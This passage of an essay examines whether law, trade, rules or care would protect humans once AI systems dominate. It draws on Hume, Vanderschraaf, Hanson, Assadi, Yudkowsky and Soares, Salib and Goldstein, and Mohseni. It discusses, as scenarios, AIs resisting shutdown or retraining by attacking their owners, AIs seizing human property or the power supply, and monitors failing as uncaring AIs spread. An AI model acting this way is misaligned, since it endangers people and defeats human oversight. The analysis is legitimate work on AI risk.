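An AI might want to promise people better terms. Thompson suggests that a ruler could gain by limiting its own power, for instance with a fixed tax schedule, because people who expect to keep more will produce more. Mohseni considers an AI that is still growing stronger. If people expect worse terms later, they may stop its development while they still can, even if both sides would have gained by continuing. A promise to share the later gains would solve this problem, but only if something could enforce it once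 the AI had become much stronger. Mohseni therefore recommends securing such commitments while the AI still needs people, because later it could dictate the terms.

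## Rules that protect parties nobody bargains with

A party too weak to hold anyone to a promise might still hope for protection from a general rule, such as a law against theft. The philosopher David Hume thought the weakest would have no claim to such protection. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a species that lives among people and is rational, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment, however badly we provoked it. Hume wrote that humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would not "lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them", and that they could have no rights or property.

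### Why Hume's creatures fall outside justice

Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, explains that Hume used the word justice for only three practices: leaving people in possession of what they have, transferring it only by consent, and keeping promises. Hume thought people first took these up out of self-interest. One farmer leaves another's corn alone because the other does the same, and both do better than if everyone grabbed what they could. Among self-interested people, such a rule can last only if each prefers to follow it when the others do.

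The powerless creatures have nothing to offer in this exchange. They couldn't take our corn if they tried, so we gain nothing when they leave it alone, and we give up whatever we could have taken from them when we leave theirs alone. Even if they were useful, we would have no reason to bargain with them, because we could order them to work.

Hume wrote that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to imagine that they stood in this relation to the native peoples, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". He seems to have thought this unjust as well as cruel, but Sugden finds it hard to know how he would have defended that view. One possible defence is that native nations could fight back, but then their rights would have weakened as European armies grew stronger.

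The philosopher David Gauthier accepted a similar limit in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives morality from what rational people would agree to for their own benefit. Animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth, he wrote, "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) quotes another philosopher's explanation that these parties offer other people no benefit beyond what those people can obtain unilaterally. A party facing a dominant agent would struggle to pass this test, because the agent can obtain anything it is able to take without bargaining. Gauthier expected some readers to object that his view violated their moral intuitions, and he asked what weight that objection could have if morality is to be part of rational choice.

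Critics call this the Vulnerability Objection. They argue that a theory doesn't count as a theory of justice if it leaves out the people who most need protection.

### A game in which some players contribute nothing

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replies that the objection assumes that only those who contribute to the gains from cooperation have a claim to share them, and that the theory does not need this assumption. He supports the reply with a game. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, describes the game as it appears in Vanderschraaf's later book.

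People meet in pairs over many rounds, and nobody knows which round will be the last. In each pair, the provider has produced a good and decides how much of it to offer the recipient. An active recipient can refuse the offer and destroy the good, which leaves both with nothing. An inactive recipient can only take what the provider gives. Most people play all three roles at different times, much as people are productive in some years and ill in others, but a few are inactive in every round.

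Everyone follows one rule. Providers give half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one, and a person becomes guilty by giving an innocent partner less than half. Active recipients refuse anything a guilty provider offers, however generous. A provider who keeps the whole good when paired with a sick partner does better in that round, but afterwards gets nothing from other providers, and active recipients destroy the goods that provider produces. People who are always inactive can never break the rule, so they stay innocent and always get half.

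A rough example shows why healthy people might want this. Suppose half of the good is 70% as satisfying as all of it. A provider who shares with a sick partner gives up 30 points of satisfaction, and the partner gains 70. Someone who spends 60 rounds providing for sick partners and 40 rounds sick gives up 1,800 points and gains 2,800. Sharing here benefits anyone who is sick more than 30% of the time. Vanderschraaf's threshold for a provider who only meets inactive partners is almost the same, at 29.29%.

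This works only if people expect to be helpless fairly often themselves and to keep meeting one another. They must also know who has cheated and be willing to punish cheats on behalf of people who can't.

Eriksson points out that once healthy people can tell who will always be inactive, they can do better still by leaving those people out, since they produce the same amount and share it with fewer. In the example, a provider who meets five such partners would save 150 points by giving them nothing, and would still get help when sick. The threat of punishment makes the sharing rule stable once people have adopted it, but suitable punishments would make almost any rule stable, including one that excludes the permanently inactive. Self-interested people could therefore live by an inclusive rule, but nothing in the game gives them a reason to choose it.

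Sugden gives another explanation of how a rule can come to protect people who have nothing to offer. He had earlier modelled a practice from British working-class communities, in which workers took up a collection for any colleague who was sick. In his model, those who failed to pay lost their claim to help until they paid again. The group could let people who can never pay keep their claim, and the practice would survive if they were few enough. But Sugden doesn't believe self-interest would lead anyone to include them, because a farmer who agrees to exchange harvest help with a neighbour would not make that agreement with someone unable to help. He suggests that people set up such schemes for mutual benefit and then extend them out of humanity or habit. As Hume put it, a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose".

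The people who contribute nothing in these games are still members of the group. A party outside it never meets a provider, and nobody becomes guilty by giving it nothing. Vanderschraaf argues that without the contribution requirement, the rules might cover embryos and some nonhuman creatures, and he concludes that the real threat to the theory is that it includes too many. But the game doesn't determine whom the members will include. A group of AI systems that sometimes broke down could insure each other with this same rule, and the risk of breaking down would give them no reason to include humans, since none of them would ever become a human who needed food.

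Van Schoelandt separates three claims: that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it cannot guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game shows that protection is possible. Van Schoelandt concedes that nobody can guarantee it, and leaves its likelihood to future research. That likelihood is what matters most to a weaker party deciding how much to rely on such rules.

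### Property law for the retired

Strong parties may need a rule for themselves that also covers outsiders, even if they have no reason to write one for outsiders alone. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in October 2009 on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He argued that they would want a place that needed their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft in check. They wouldn't look for a country where people were stupid and sickly, or choose by how its citizens answered a survey about values. Someone choosing where to retire would care less about demand for their skills, but just as much about theft.

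Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will be like retirees who live on what they own. In such a rich economy, their savings would buy a comfortable life. This avoids the main weakness of relying on comparative advantage, because nobody has to want human labour. But it works only if the robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves. Hanson states this condition but doesn't argue that the robots would meet it.

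In a later post, *Retiring Humans*, Hanson described giving a talk to about 70 retired people. Many thought that only empathy stops others from killing retirees and taking their things, while Hanson thought there were economic reasons too. An Econlib review (2016) of his book *The Age of Em* called his version of this hope much weaker than it looks.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that superhuman AIs would have an economic reason not to rob people. If a coalition of AIs did so, each member would have to wonder whether it might be next. Even an AI that kept all its property would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing if they expected to lose the proceeds. Assadi compares people to Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth apart from federal property. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, but they don't. In a 2026 AXRP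 interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he argues for giving AIs property rights so that they come to rely on the system that also protects people.

How well this protects people depends on how much they own. Suppose an AI would become 1% richer by joining in the seizure of all human property. If joining raised its own chance of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point, it would do better to leave people alone. But suppose people own 90% of everything when AIs become strong enough to take it. Taking it would make the AIs ten times richer, so on average they would gain even with an 89% chance of later losing everything. Hanson's retirees would therefore be safest once the AI economy had grown so large that their savings were a tiny part of it, and in much more danger before that, while they still owned most of what the AIs wanted.

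### Fewer decisions

It can also take less effort to follow a rule than to decide each case separately. An agent that never robs any household doesn't have to find out who lives there, what they could offer or whether they could retaliate. Suppose the agent could safely rob one household in ten, gaining $20, but it costs $5 per household to find out which. The agent would spend $50 on average to find a household it could rob for $20, so it does better to leave every household alone. The rule protects even households the agent has never noticed, which bargaining can't do.

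This protection weakens when the agent can think with less effort. If checking a household costs 50 cents, the agent spends $5 on checks to gain $20, and robbery becomes worthwhile. A harsh rule can also save as much effort as a kind one. If no human could retaliate, an agent could take whatever humans owned without checking anyone. Saving effort therefore explains why an agent would follow some general rule, but not why that rule would protect people.

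*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that another advantage of rules is that outsiders can check whether a powerful agent follows them. People can't foresee what a much cleverer agent would do with a given set of values, so they can't easily tell from its behaviour whether it has them. Outsiders already struggle to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and it is virtually impossible for them to work out whether its decisions about breaks are the best by some agreed set of values. Even so, according to the reply, values would probably matter more if one AI quickly became powerful enough to control everything.

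### Leaving a class out

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from law in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They think AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief who will rob the neighbours. Humans never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often didn't respect the property of people from other cultures.

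Assadi's argument works only if AIs can't be sure that seizures of human property would stop with humans. But the line between AIs and humans may be as clear to them as the line between farmers and hens is to us. American slaveholders bought land, signed contracts and sued each other for generations under laws that treated enslaved people as property. An ageing AI would have reason to oppose a rule that stripped the less capable of their property, because newer systems would soon surpass it too, but a rule that excluded only humans would not threaten it.

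Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may be able to trust each other in ways people can't join in. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. An AI that could read another's intentions wouldn't need to guess them from how the other treated humans. People probably couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. It is also unclear whether there would be several AIs that needed a law between them, because one might get far enough ahead to control everything.

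They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They predict that humans would end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could say when or how. The comparison is a little unfair to people, who can read a contract and notice when somebody breaks it, though noticing helps only if a court will enforce the contract.

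A rule can ruin humans even if it applies equally to humans and AIs. In the widget example, the machine would pay more rent for the person's plot than the person can earn by making gadgets. Suppose AIs that controlled the government taxed all land at its full rental value. Human and AI landowners would face the same tax, and no one would break into anyone's home. But the person would owe more tax than they could earn from gadgets, so they would either lose the land or rent it to the machine and pay all the rent in tax.

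### Giving AIs something to lose

Hanson hopes that AIs would respect people's property, but Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want people to respect AIs' property first. Today an AI is itself the property of the company that made it, and the company will want to switch it off or retrain it if their goals differ. A capable AI will want to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein argue that each side then does best to attack, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

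Threatening AIs with legal penalties adds little, because an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has almost nothing to lose. A right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem either, since the AI couldn't trust people to keep honouring it when that hurt them. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. They illustrate what contracts do with a simple sale in which the buyer can refuse to pay and the seller can refuse to deliver.

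| | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One cheats | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Both refuse | 1 each | 1 each |

A contract makes keeping the bargain the better choice for each side. Without one, each side gains by cheating no matter what the other does, so both refuse and get a payoff of 1.

A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the winner would leave no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on ordinary deals, such as a vaccine in return for computing power. They expect the value of many future deals to outweigh what either side could seize now. An AI with property also has something to lose in court, so courts can deter it from fraud or violence. They would not give AIs rights to improve or copy themselves without oversight, or broad rights to privacy, because these could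 make people less safe.

This protection depends on trade, with courts enforcing the bargains, so it doesn't help a party nobody wants to trade with. Salib and Goldstein recognize this. They exclude from their argument AIs so powerful that they "may simply not need anything from humans", and accept that the rights would do little good once humans no longer had a comparative advantage.

They illustrate the limit with an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If a shortage of chips holds it back, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If a shortage of energy holds it back, it saves energy by maintaining the servers itself. In that case, it has a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Assadi would also let AIs own property, but he intends his argument to cover people with nothing to sell.

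### Who would enforce the law?

A law that protected people after they lost all leverage would need an enforcer. Mohseni argues that relying on an enforcer only moves the problem. If another AI enforces the law, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If a constraint inside the AI itself enforces the law, that constraint is a form of alignment, which means making the AI's goals agree with human ones. And if AI remains a tool, most people depend on whoever controls it.

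Enforcement also has to be strict enough to outweigh the advantage of leaving people nothing. In Mohseni's model, if caring AIs leave people a tenth of the resources, AIs that leave people nothing spread unless they expect to lose at least a tenth in penalties. If a court caught half of these AIs, it would have to confiscate at least a fifth of what they held. If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, they catch fewer offenders as the uncaring AIs spread.

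Law can still be useful. An enforcer that cares about people could protect them from many AIs that don't, and a rule gives people something definite to check. But a legal title to land doesn't protect its owner unless someone is willing and strong enough to defend it.

### Care without a deal

Hume thought people owed his powerless creatures gentle treatment. Sugden stresses that Hume didn't regard duties of humanity as weaker than duties of justice. A father's duty to look after his children is as strict as a duty to repay a debt, even though the children have given him nothing. Hume also thought the rich were morally obliged to share what they could spare with people in need. The two kinds of duty arise from different feelings, and for Hume duties of humanity arise from natural sympathy. A dominant agent without that sympathy would lack this motive to be gentle.

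Care can protect a party that can't resist or offer anything in return. In Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs people still leaves them a share of resources if it gives enough weight to their welfare. Mohseni also reports the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. A little care may not be enough. If the AI's goal is unlimited, it gives up more by leaving people the same share as it gets better at turning resources into what it wants, so it has to care more to keep leaving them that share.

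Salib and Goldstein say people have a "spotty, at best" history of granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice. Factory farming, for example, is legal and common even though many animals can suffer, and many consumers will pay only a little to prevent that suffering.

Care for particular people can also leave others out. Eriksson considers the suggestion that severely disabled people have a claim to support because productive people love them. Most parents love their disabled children, but the children may outlive their parents and find nobody else who loves them. If disabled people's survival depended on making someone feel loved, that person could also mistreat them and still keep their affection.

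A caring agent could reduce these problems by turning its care into a general rule. Parishes in eighteenth-century Britain had a legal duty to support their destitute inhabitants, and they funded this support with local property taxes. Poor people didn't have to offer the taxpayers anything or win their affection, but the duty covered only a parish's own inhabitants.
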